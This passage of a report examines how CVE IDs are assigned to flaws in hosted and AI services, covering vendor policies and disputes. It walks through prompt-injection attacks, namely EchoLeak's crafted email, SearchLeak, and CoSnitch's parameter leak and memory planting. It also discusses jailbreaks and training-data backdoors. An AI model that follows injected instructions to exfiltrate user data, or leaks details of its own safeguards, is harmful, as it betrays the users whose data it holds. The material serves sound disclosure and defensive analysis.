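| Customer action | Nothing to install. Review any files held in the service between the two dates. | None given |
| Reference | ExampleCo's public advisory | Microsoft's public advisory |

Only some of these fields are compulsory. A record must have an affected product, a vulnerability type or cause, a description in English, a public reference and any tag that applies. Rule 5.1.3 includes dates alongside versions as a way to identify the affected product, so ExampleCo can use dates for a service without version numbers. Identifying the fixed version is only recommended, and a severity score is not listed as required. The description must not credit the researcher, but ExampleCo can do that in an optional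 field.

The score of 6.5 comes from answering the CVSS questions as Microsoft did, except that ExampleCo's attacker can read data but not alter it. The score would be the same if the leak had lasted 40 minutes or exposed ten users instead of a million. A customer judging their exposure therefore needs the dates more than the score.

Google already uses dates in place of version numbers. A Google Cloud bulletin for CVE-2026-4644 covers versions of its Integration Connectors service before 11 December 2025, the day of the patch, and says customers don't need to do anything. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-1727* gives a cut-off of 12 December 2025 for Agentspace, a hosted AI service from Google. That flaw let an attacker create storage areas with predictable names before the victim did, and so collect the victim's data. vuln.today's *Google Cloud* gives a cut-off of 27 April 2026 for a flaw in Vertex AI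 Search for Commerce that exposed one customer's data to another.

A cut-off date shows when the exposure ended but not when it began. A company that had used Agentspace for a year couldn't tell from that date whether it had been exposed for a week or the whole year. ExampleCo's record gives both dates, which is more than the binding rules require. Some vendors may not know exactly when a flaw first appeared, but an approximate start date would still help.

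### What Microsoft's record leaves out

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send requests for them, often to internal systems the attacker couldn't reach directly. Microsoft's record has everything the binding rules require. A customer can learn from it that part of Azure's notification system had a high-severity flaw. ZeroPath, a security company, also quotes a statement in Microsoft's advisory that the flaw had "already been fully mitigated".

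The record does not include the date the flaw appeared or the date it was fixed. Microsoft reserved the number on 16 April, but CNAs can reserve numbers in advance, so that date doesn't establish when the company learned of the flaw. The record also omits which systems or data an attacker could have reached, how many customers the flaw affected, and whether Microsoft checked its logs for misuse. On 9 May, CISA added an assessment of "none" for exploitation, which was based on what CISA knew and does not replace an investigation by Microsoft.

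So the record is enough to distinguish this flaw from others and to keep a rough count of a provider's serious flaws. It is much less useful for the risk assessment mentioned in rule 4.2.2.2, because a customer checking their own logs for suspicious activity wouldn't know which months to search.

The entry also shows how tools made for installed software handle hosted flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 7 October 2026, five months after Microsoft announced that the flaw was fully mitigated, its estimate for this flaw was still about 0.7%, higher than for half of all CVE IDs. Red Hat had also issued a machine-readable notice confirming that its own software was not affected. These are small examples of the wasted effort that HSSEDI predicted in 2016, and software could avoid most of it by checking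 the tag.

### The Convercent dispute

In December 2025 VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company and CNA, published two records for Convercent and then withdrew them. Convercent is a hosted platform, run by EQS Group, where employees report misconduct at their companies.

The researcher, who uses the name Yuffie Kisaragi, had published the findings on 4 December. In *Multiple Security Misconfigurations and Customer Enumeration Exposure in Convercent Whistleblowing Platform* (2025), Kisaragi reported contacting EQS in September and November without a reply. Convercent's pages lacked several security headers, instructions that make a browser block certain attacks, and the site handled login cookies inconsistently. A lookup on the site also gave the names of client companies to anyone who queried it, without a login. Kisaragi rated the findings critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

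VulnCheck assigned CVE-2025-34411 to the lookup and CVE-2025-34412 to the headers and cookies. It scored the lookup at only 6.9 in its own advisory. EQS then asked for both IDs to be removed, and VulnCheck agreed. The official reason, in NVD's *CVE-2025-34412*, is that the ID "identified a vulnerability in a SaaS product that does not require user action". SaaS, or software as a service, means hosted software.

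On 20 January 2026, Art Manion, by then a member of the CVE Board, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He pointed out that the provider-only restriction no longer existed, and that leaving the two records published with the exclusively-hosted-service tag would have been acceptable, and even preferable.

Wade Sparks (2026), an analyst at VulnCheck, replied the next day that the vendor mitigates such flaws itself and that VulnCheck did not want to contribute "unactionable CVE records". Sparks cited the CVE Program's 2022 article on cloud services, which also appeared in the newsletter. But that article explained the old rule 7.4.4, which had lapsed in August 2024. Sparks also told Kisaragi that MITRE or another research CNA might still assign an ID.

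Marco Ermini (2026), chief information security officer at EQS, argued instead that the findings were either minor or not vulnerabilities. He said the lookup was public by design because it filled a drop-down list of customers who had explicitly agreed to appear there. He also disputed the timeline, dating Kisaragi's report to 4 December and saying it had gone to a junk folder.

Ermini's argument is a better reason for withdrawing the IDs than the one VulnCheck gave. If the customers did agree to be listed, the lookup exposed nothing confidential, and under rule 4.1.2 behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Missing headers usually make some other attack easier but rarely allow one on their own. The rules list a CNA's decision that no vulnerability exists among the common reasons for rejecting a published ID.

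VulnCheck instead still called the findings vulnerabilities but rejected the IDs because users had nothing to do. Customer action is not one of the conditions in 4.2.2.1, and Google and Microsoft have both published records for hosted flaws that required none. VulnCheck probably stayed within the binding rules anyway, because a CNA may reject a published record if it explains why. VulnCheck could also argue that it rejected the IDs because customers didn't need to act, not because of the technology, since some hosted flaws do require customers to act. But a CNA that always reasoned this way would leave out nearly every flaw that a provider could fix alone, which is close to the policy the Board abandoned in 2024.

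Ermini also argued that learning about a bug in a hosted application does not help its users in any way. Olle Johansson (2026) disagreed in a message to a mailing list of the web security organisation OWASP. Johansson argued that someone running a complex system that depends on several hosted services would "surely want to know" about a problem and whether the provider had fixed it.

EQS did tell its customers, through an online portal called the Trust Center. It was also applying to become a CNA. A CNA must publish advisories for the flaws it numbers where anyone can read them without a login, so a notice in a customer portal would not be enough. Under EQS Group's reporting terms, researchers may not tell any other party about a flaw, including computer emergency teams, and EQS will obtain any CVE number itself. A CNA with terms like these would probably lose its right of first refusal under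 3.2.4.2 if it offered no other way to request an ID.

VulDB (2025), a commercial vulnerability database, now labels CVE-2025-34411 a "False Positive" and suggests that readers consider disregarding it. That label matches EQS's view of the lookup, but the only reason VulnCheck gave for its decision was that users didn't need to take any action.

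## Which flaws in AI systems count as vulnerabilities?

Under the CVE Program's definition, vulnerabilities include a missing access check in an AI company's web service and a prompt injection that leaks a customer's data. A jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, usually isn't a vulnerability, and neither is a false answer. Poisoned training data is a borderline case. The classification matters because the program's recommendations on publishing flaws and assigning IDs apply only to vulnerabilities.

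Most disagreements are about which security property the flaw breaks and whether someone can fix it separately from other flaws. Under Rule 4.1.9, CNAs should consider whether flaws are "independently fixable" when counting vulnerabilities. A flaw doesn't need a fix to get a CVE ID, though people who oppose IDs for AI flaws often point out that nobody can patch these flaws cleanly.

Vendors decide for themselves which reports to accept. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner and looked for their policies on reporting flaws. They found that 96 vendors (36%) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. They divided the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages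 and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement).

The last column of the table shows how many times the policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Flaw | Security property broken | Can the provider fix it separately? | In scope / out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | Confidentiality, and integrity if the attacker can change data | Yes, in ordinary code | Data access 9 / 0; authorization 8 / 0 |
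| Prompt injection that leaks data | Confidentiality | Usually, by changing the application; the model may stay susceptible | Prompt injection 10 / 4 |
| Jailbreak | Often none, though it breaks the developer's rules on content | Partly; a reworded attempt may still work | 3 / 8 |
| Poisoned training data | Integrity of the model's answers | Yes, by replacing or retraining the model | 6 / 1 |
| Harmful or false answer | None, unless an attacker caused it | Rarely one answer at a time | Harmful or insecure output 10 / 12; hallucination 1 / 6 |

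These numbers are small, and most come from companies that build models. A vendor's scope mainly determines which reports it will review or pay for, so a company may exclude jailbreaks from its scope and still fix them. Even so, vendors agreed most about kinds of flaws that existed long before AI assistants.

### Access checks and prompt injection

The missing access check in ExampleCo's file search broke confidentiality, and a developer could fix it by adding one check. The flaw's classification doesn't depend on the files belonging to an AI assistant. People who oppose giving it a CVE ID, such as Ermini of EQS, object to IDs for hosted services generally and would also oppose one for a similar flaw in a payroll website.

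The CWE catalogue now has a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, according to the history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024). It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. The copy of the entry in GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists harm to confidentiality, integrity and access control, with the last two depending on how the application uses the model. For example, an injected instruction could empty the inbox of an assistant that manages email, but it can do little to a chatbot with no access to private data or tools.

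GitLab has given CVE IDs to at least two prompt injections that exposed private issues. It classified CVE-2024-3303 under CWE-1427 and the later CVE-2025-6945 under CWE-77. A search of the CVE list for either weakness type would therefore find only one of them.

### EchoLeak, a hosted prompt injection with a CVE ID

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a hosted assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails, documents and chats. It looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt, so a stranger's email can end up in the same prompt as confidential files. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that a single crafted email could make Copilot gather private data and send it to the attacker, without the recipient clicking anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Windows Central's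 *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* lists chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint files and Teams conversations among the data at risk. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Neither company found evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

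Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its report. The copy kept by GCVE (2025) has the exclusively-hosted-service tag and a single dash for the affected version. It gives no date for the start of the exposure or for the fix. Microsoft's one-sentence description attributes the flaw to "AI command injection" and does not mention email. Readers have to follow the record's link to Aim Labs to learn how the attack reached Copilot.

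Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, while NVD scored it at 7.5, which is high. They agreed that an attacker could work over the network, with little difficulty, without an account and without help from the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. But Microsoft counted a small effect on integrity where NVD counted none. They also disagreed about scope, the CVSS term for whether an attack harms anything beyond the component that contains the flaw. Microsoft judged that it did, and changing only the scope rating to match Microsoft's would have raised NVD's score to 8.6.

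The scores differ in scope because it is hard to say where an AI assistant's boundaries are. If Copilot and the documents it can reach form one system, the harm stayed inside that system. The harm crossed a boundary if Copilot is instead a separate component that was supposed to keep a stranger's instructions away from those documents. Each score is consistent with one of these descriptions.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System kept rating EchoLeak after the repair, as it did the Azure flaw. On 16 November 2026, 18 months after the repair, it still estimated the chance of exploitation at about 7%, higher than for 94% of CVE IDs.

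EchoLeak also raises the question of separate fixes, because it resembled earlier attacks. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Such attacks require an assistant that can read private data, take in text from an attacker and send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in Copilot itself, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar leak in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025.

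If the underlying weakness is in every language model, these flaws are arguably all one vulnerability. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable implementation must get its own ID if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, they must all share one. Amazon stopped a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, without having to stop the model from following hidden instructions. That suggests developers can use these models more safely, which favours separate IDs. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate IDs.

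### Jailbreaks and imperfect filters

The EchoLeak attack got past several defences. One of them, Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*, was a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions. If the attack had done nothing else, it probably wouldn't have deserved an ID. Under rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. New malware gets past malware scanners all the time, for example, and people would learn little about a scanner from an ID for each success.

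The rule has two exceptions. A bypass can count if the technique it bypasses is fundamentally ineffective, or if the implementation of that technique has a specific vulnerability. An example of the second is a content filter that checks typed messages but skips uploaded files because of a coding mistake. A developer can fix that mistake, which is different from the errors of a filter that checks everything and sometimes misclassifies it.

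The CVE program's AI working group has made a similar distinction. Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?* that one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt injection generally wouldn't get a CVE ID if it only bypasses detection, but could if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. Some vendors' policies likewise count a manipulated answer as a vulnerability only if it changes a victim's account or data.

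This line excludes most jailbreaks, because a user who talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden hasn't gained access to anyone else's files. Google excluded jailbreaks for this reason, noting that they affect only the user's own session. But a model's trained refusals are not obviously a "detection technique", so rule 4.1.6 may not cover them. Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability then depends on whether a developer's ban on, say, instructions for making weapons is a "security policy". The ban protects people outside the system, whereas the rules' examples of security impact concern an attacker's access to the system or the system's availability. I expect most CNAs to read the term narrowly, though the definition doesn't require them to.

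Counting jailbreaks would also be difficult. Thousands of differently worded prompts may exploit the same gap in a model's training, and blocking one may not block the others. Under rule 4.2.12, a CNA that can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single ID, so a CNA that accepted jailbreaks as vulnerabilities would not need an ID for every prompt.

Under Rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still can't clearly decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability should assign an ID, so that people can identify and discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. Manion made much the same argument for cloud flaws in 2018. The rule applies only when the CNA itself is undecided, so a vendor that is confident a jailbreak is not a vulnerability can decline to assign an ID, even if many researchers disagree.

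Even specialists have disagreed about which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities. The AI working group grew out of informal meetings in 2024 and had 30 members by December. That month, a member of the CVE Board warned that without clear guidance, outside organisations might decide which AI flaws belonged in CVE. The group surveyed people on which cases deserved an ID and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Board, 2025).

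By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The August 2026 rules on what counts as a vulnerability mention neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks.

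The types of flaw that count as vulnerabilities could still change. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new types as technology and attitudes change. Its example is protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted. If a consensus forms around a vulnerability-like issue, rule 4.4.4 requires the program to consider updating its guidance.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add material to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might mislabel any picture containing a certain mark. This breaks integrity, because the attacker has changed the product's behavior without permission.

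Under the CVE rules, the CNA decides what counts as a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.8 allows a CNA to treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, with examples including backdoors and similar supply chain compromises. A poisoned model fits that description fairly well. Its developer can replace the affected version with a clean one, so the flaw is easier to distinguish from other flaws than a jailbreak is.

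Flaws in AI systems are harder to find than flaws in conventional software. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* points out that attacks on a model's data and algorithms can stay hidden for long periods because most security tools are designed for software that follows fixed rules. Researchers with a downloaded model can at least test the same file repeatedly, but to retest a hosted model they depend on the provider to keep the old version available.

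*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues for a separate repository for AI vulnerabilities because they often come from training data, model architecture or learning algorithms, while conventional ones usually come from coding errors or misconfiguration. That is a good reason to record different details, such as the origin of the data, but it doesn't show that data poisoning falls outside CVE, whose definition refers to weaknesses in a product and doesn't require a coding error.

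### Harmful and false answers

In August 2024 the working group was considering whether poor-quality output from an AI product should get a CVE ID. Its notes to the CVE Board (2024) included the example of a company using a product trained on medical conditions for business problems. The answers would be bad, but no attacker would gain anything, so rule 4.1.2 counts against calling this a vulnerability.

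A single bad answer is also weak evidence of a flaw. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that reports about machine learning models must meet thresholds of statistical validity, and that concerns such as bias extend beyond the usual scope of security vulnerabilities. A reporter would need to show how often a model gives the wrong answer, and under what conditions, before a developer could tell whether a change had helped.

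A false answer can be a security problem if an attacker causes it. For example, an attacker could hide text on a web page that makes an assistant give a customer the wrong bank details. This attack, called prompt injection, damages the integrity of the answer, and the customer could lose money even if no data leaks. If the model gave the same wrong details through its own error, that would not be a vulnerability.

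If CVE leaves out ordinary harmful answers, it omits much of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. A vendor could therefore publish every vulnerability it fixed without reporting any of these content failures.

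### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE IDs should almost never go to a model itself. NVIDIA makes AI chips and software for running models, and flaws in that software do receive CVE IDs.

The argument starts from a definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition resembles the first part of the CVE Program's but omits the second part, which covers violations of a security policy. The omission matters most for models that developers have promised will keep certain information secret.

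NVIDIA describes models as mathematical systems stored in files, which do nothing until other software loads them. That software handles sessions, permissions and data processing, so NVIDIA locates the vulnerabilities there. The distinction is useful to someone who downloads a model. For example, if opening a model file runs hidden code, the user can switch to a safer file format and keep the same weights. Customers of a hosted assistant receive the model and the surrounding code as one product and can't replace either. For them, the location of the flaw affects how a CNA should describe the vulnerability, but not whether the product has one.

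A model under attack is usually working as designed. NVIDIA compares it to a database in an SQL injection attack, where an application includes an attacker's text in a query without checking it. The database answers the query correctly, and the fault is in the application. The comparison fits EchoLeak well, because Copilot passed a stranger's email to a model that had access to private files. It fits less well when a developer has trained a model to ignore instructions in such material, because a model that follows them anyway is not working as designed.

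NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model deserves an ID:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it?

It answers no to both in almost every case, because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, mislead it or extract its training data. A CVE ID for the general fact that language models can be jailbroken would be useless, but individual SQL injections get their own IDs even though they all belong to a well-known class. CWE describes such classes, and according to Cisco, a working group has been extending it to AI.

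NVIDIA's position is harder to defend when a model leaks training data. Suppose one version of a hosted model reproduces private phone numbers from its training data and the next version doesn't. NVIDIA would treat this as expected behaviour and leave the application to limit it. But the leak has still exposed people's private numbers, and the problem is specific to a version that the provider can replace.

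NVIDIA concludes that CVE IDs for models would add noise without helping anyone decide what to do. It allows one possible exception, deliberate poisoning that plants a reproducible backdoor in a particular set of weights, although it thinks supply chain checks are often a better response. The concern about noise is reasonable, but NVIDIA's argument leaves out customers who can't repair a flaw and still need to assess their risk.

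Even if NVIDIA is right, its argument gives the provider of a hosted assistant little reason to withhold an ID for a data leak. Copilot is an application, so EchoLeak would still have received its ID. The argument mainly affects jailbreaks, memorised training data and attempts to copy a model. Vendors take copying seriously, and in the study by Piao and colleagues, nine of the ten policies that mentioned it put it in scope. But copying mostly harms the vendor, so customers have less need of a public record.

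### How many CVE Records concern AI?

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The system followed an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. It sorted the records into three groups: those unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and "adversarial AI", meaning attacks on AI systems themselves. It then matched the adversarial cases to a NIST list of attack types.

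About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial vulnerabilities made up 0.52%, or about 670. Adversarial vulnerabilities began to appear more often in 2024, but some of NIST's attack types still had few records.

The adversarial figure is sensitive to small errors. If the system had wrongly labeled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the total it found. Short descriptions make such errors more likely, and Maugeri recommends adding the full text of advisories in future work.

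The total also depends on what counts as AI-related. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a Trend Micro count of more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of all CVEs that year. That is more than Maugeri found in almost five years, and growth alone can't explain so large a gap. Neither count can include flaws that providers fixed in hosted services without publishing a CVE record.

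## What have the large AI vendors committed to?

Microsoft and Google Cloud have promised to assign CVE IDs to critical flaws in their hosted services, even when customers don't need to take any action. OpenAI generally doesn't assign IDs to flaws on its own servers. Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, but the terms it had published for outside researchers by then don't mention CVE IDs. The CVE program only recommends publishing flaws in hosted services, so each company sets its own policy and can change it.

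| Vendor | CVE IDs for hosted flaws? | Severity | Flaws its own staff find | Where advisories appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, even if customers need do nothing | Critical | Not excluded | Security Update Guide |
| Google Cloud | Yes, even if customers need do nothing | Critical | Not excluded | Google Cloud Security Bulletins |
| Other Google products, probably including the Gemini app | On request | Any valid vulnerability | No promise | No page named |
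| Amazon Web Services | Assigns some | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Generally no | Exploitable and "important" | Excluded | OpenAI Trust Portal |
| Anthropic | No promise in its researcher terms | None given | No promise | None named |

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks and false answers from these policies and take reports of them through separate channels.

### Microsoft and two Copilot flaws

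In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE IDs for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers had to act, so that the company and its partners could learn from them. Lisa Olson, who wrote the announcement, had proposed in 2018 that cloud flaws get IDs only where customers had something to do after the fix. Olson accepted that some customers wouldn't want to spend time on the new records, so Microsoft added a column to its Security Update Guide, the site where it lists vulnerabilities, to show whether customers need to act. It put a matching note in the data feed so that customers' software can filter the records.

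The promise applies no matter who finds the flaw, including Microsoft's own engineers. But it covers only flaws that Microsoft rates critical, and outsiders can't check the rating of a flaw they have never heard of.

In 2026 Microsoft's Copilot assistants had at least two flaws with CVE IDs, both found by the security company Varonis. One, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), was in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* describes an attack that combined prompt injection with ordinary web security flaws. A crafted link could make Copilot expose emails and authentication codes. The OECD's entry, which an AI system wrote, classifies SearchLeak as an incident in which harm occurred, but it describes only what an attacker could have done and identifies no victim.

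CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301, was in Copilot Personal, the free consumer assistant. A link to Copilot can fill in a message, but the user normally still has to press send. Varonis's researchers asked Copilot whether a link could make it run a command without that step. Copilot answered no and explained which safeguards prevented it. The researchers kept asking follow-up questions until one of its explanations disclosed an undocumented web parameter that did exactly this. United Nations University's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* sets out what they could then do:

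1. The victim clicks a link containing the hidden parameter. Copilot runs the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loads, and closing the tab doesn't stop it.
2. The prompt has the same access as the user, including to any Gmail, Google Drive or calendar account connected to Copilot. In the demonstration, Copilot extracted whole emails, some containing passwords, and sent the data to an outside server.
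3. A web page with invisible text can also plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asks for a summary of the page. Copilot keeps this memory between conversations, so the instructions survive a change of password or device.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft patched it and published the CVE ID on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Neither company found evidence that attackers had used it.

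CoSnitch had a CVSS score of 8.8, which is rated high; critical scores start at 9.0. Microsoft also has its own severity labels, so the score alone doesn't show that the company went beyond its promise. But Microsoft does assign CVE IDs to flaws in a free consumer assistant as well as in products that businesses pay for. Copilot's users had a reason to know about CoSnitch, because the only reliable way to remove planted instructions was to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand.

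### Google Cloud's promise and its bulletins

Google Cloud made almost the same promise later in 2024, according to Kovacs in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. It said it would assign CVE IDs to critical flaws even if customers had nothing to patch, and publish advisories on its Security Bulletins page.

In practice, Google Cloud has gone further. Its *Security bulletins* include a critical flaw, CVE-2026-14934, that could have let an attacker take over other customers' code repositories in three services, including Colab Enterprise, a notebook service for AI and data work. They also list CVE IDs for flaws in hosted services that Google rated high rather than critical. One of these, CVE-2026-12715, let any signed-in user of Firebase Studio, a tool for building apps with AI, download other customers' source code.

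Below that level, the practice varies. A medium-severity flaw in Cloud Logging that could have sent a customer's logs to an attacker indefinitely has a bulletin but no CVE ID. Yet a hosted flaw in Apigee, another Google Cloud service, received an ID with a score of only 5.9, according to vuln.today. Customers therefore can't assume that a service without CVE IDs has had no medium-severity flaws.

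Google Cloud's promise, as Kovacs reports it, has no deadline for publication. Comparing the bulletins with the repair dates in vuln.today's machine-written summaries gives an idea of the delay:

- For the repository flaw, 64 days passed between the repair and the bulletin.
- For Firebase Studio, it was 70 days.
- For a leak of request logs from App Engine, a service for running web applications, it was 76 days.

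Vuln.today's dates suggest that other notices took much longer. Its entry for the Integration Connectors flaw is dated almost nine months after Google's repair. A delay does less harm with a hosted service than with installed software, because attackers can't use the flaw in the meantime. But customers who need to search their logs may have already deleted them.

For the repository flaw, vuln.today gives a start date of October 2025 and a repair date of 10 May 2026, so customers could tell which seven months to examine. Google evidently can work out and publish an exposure window for a hosted AI service, at least sometimes.

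### A tag that two vendors use differently from the rules

Microsoft and Google Cloud both announced that the exclusively-hosted-service tag would mean customers didn't need to take any action. But under the CVE program's rules, the tag only shows where the product runs.

Google wrote that the Firebase Studio flaw required no action because it had repaired its servers. It then suggested that users who had stored sensitive information in the service, such as the secret keys their software uses to reach Gemini, might want to replace those keys as a precaution. A security team that discarded every notice marked "no action required" would have missed this advice.

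A Google Cloud notice from February 2026 had the opposite problem. It described a flaw in the Vertex AI software kit as being "on Exclusively-Hosted-Service", but told customers to install version 1.131.0 or later. The flaw, CVE-2026-2472, let an attacker run code in a victim's notebook by planting it in the results of a model evaluation. The notice's wording was wrong on the point that matters most to customers who rely on it, which is whether they have to install the fix themselves.

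Inconsistent labelling also makes it hard to compare vendors by counting tagged records. By 10 September 2026, vuln.today had listed 22 Google Cloud CVEs and labelled three of them as hosted. One of the three was for Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers can download. At least 11 of the unlabelled entries were for flaws that Google had fixed on its own servers, including the one in Vertex AI Search for Commerce.

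At least six of Google's CVE IDs from 2026 concern hosted services for building or using AI: Colab Enterprise, Firebase Studio, Vertex AI Experiments, Vertex AI Search for Commerce, Dialogflow CX (which companies use to build chatbots) and Agentspace. The number of IDs depends on how many services a company sells, how many flaws people find in them, and how many of those flaws the company publishes, so comparing Google's count with Microsoft's two Copilot IDs would not show which company's services are safer, or even which company is more open.

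Kovacs reports that Amazon Web Services has also been issuing CVE IDs for its cloud products. Customers can't predict from this practice alone which flaws they'll be notified about, as they could with a stated threshold.

### Is the Gemini app covered?

Google Cloud's promise covers Google Cloud products, including Gemini Enterprise, which GCVE's *Gemini Enterprise (Formerly Agentspace)* links to CVE-2026-1727. The promise doesn't cover the Gemini app that the public uses, which is a separate product.

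A weaker, company-wide Google policy probably does cover the Gemini app. Google promises to issue a CVE ID on request for any valid vulnerability within its CNAs' scope. The policy does not name the app, but Google (2024) directs people who want an ID to its bug bounty programme. The AI part of that programme has Gemini Apps in its top tier, according to SecurityWeek, and accepts reports of attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw of this type, in which a crafted prompt made Gemini send a user's location and saved information to an attacker's website. A researcher who reported such a flaw would have a good case for getting an ID on request.

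Unlike the Cloud promise, the company-wide policy has no severity threshold, but someone has to request a CVE ID. If Google's own engineers find and fix a flaw in the Gemini app, no outsider knows to request one. Venables (2024), then Google Cloud's security chief, argued in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that AI vendors should share research on vulnerabilities in their own technology, and used flaws that Google's teams had found in Vertex AI as the example. The same argument applies to the Gemini app.

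### OpenAI and server-side flaws

Under its assignment policy, dated 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) will generally assign a CVE ID to an exploitable and important flaw in software that it distributes, but will generally not reserve one for "server-side issues". This is much narrower than its description of itself as the CNA for vulnerabilities in its "products and services", which sounds as though it includes ChatGPT. The policy covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, and it excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add a layer of defence.

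These exclusions cover most of what could go wrong with a hosted assistant. If ExampleCo had the same policy, its 40-day leak of customers' files would normally get no CVE ID, even though an outside researcher reported it and anyone with an account could have exploited it.

OpenAI's policy comes close to breaking rule 4.2.3, which bans deciding whether to assign a CVE ID by type of technology alone. If a researcher reported two equally serious flaws to OpenAI, one in a desktop program and one in ChatGPT's web service, the desktop flaw would normally get an ID and the ChatGPT flaw would not, even though the only difference is where the code runs.

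The wording of OpenAI's policy makes it hard to argue that its decisions depend on whether users need to act, which is a permissible reason. OpenAI assigns IDs for distributed software, "including" flaws that require user action. This implies that some flaws get an ID even when users don't need to do anything, as with a program that updates itself. If a desktop flaw can get an ID without requiring user action, then the lack of required action doesn't explain how OpenAI treats ChatGPT.

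The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy is a better defence, because it leaves OpenAI free to assign IDs for some server-side flaws. Publishing the policy therefore doesn't by itself break the rule, but refusing an ID for a particular flaw only because it was on OpenAI's servers would.

Excluding internal discoveries breaks no binding rule, though it goes against the program's recommendation to publish seriously harmful flaws.

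OpenAI followed this policy in June 2026, when it published CVE-2026-11326 for Atlas, its user-installed web browser. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), Atlas gave special privileges to any page on an openai.com address. An attacker who exploited a separate flaw in OpenAI's web forum could use those privileges to read a victim's browsing history and to open or close tabs. OpenAI fixed Atlas by limiting the privileges to chatgpt.com pages and told users to upgrade.

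The attack needed both the browser flaw and the forum flaw. The CVE record lists Atlas as the affected product and mentions the forum flaw, which was on OpenAI's servers, only as part of the explanation. OpenAI scored the Atlas flaw at 6.0, or medium, so its "important" threshold for installed software is lower than the "critical" threshold that Microsoft and Google promise for hosted services. The repaired version is 1.2025.288.15. If the middle numbers mean the 288th day of 2025, the version dates from 15 October 2025, more than seven months before the record.

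A hosted OpenAI product has also had a CVE ID. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes CVE-2025-7021, from July 2025, for Operator, an agent that controlled a web browser for its user. An attacker could cover the screen with fake browser controls and capture passwords typed into them. The ID shows that an ordinary CVE Record can describe a flaw in a hosted AI agent, but it isn't an exception to OpenAI's policy, which came later.

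### Anthropic's authority to assign IDs

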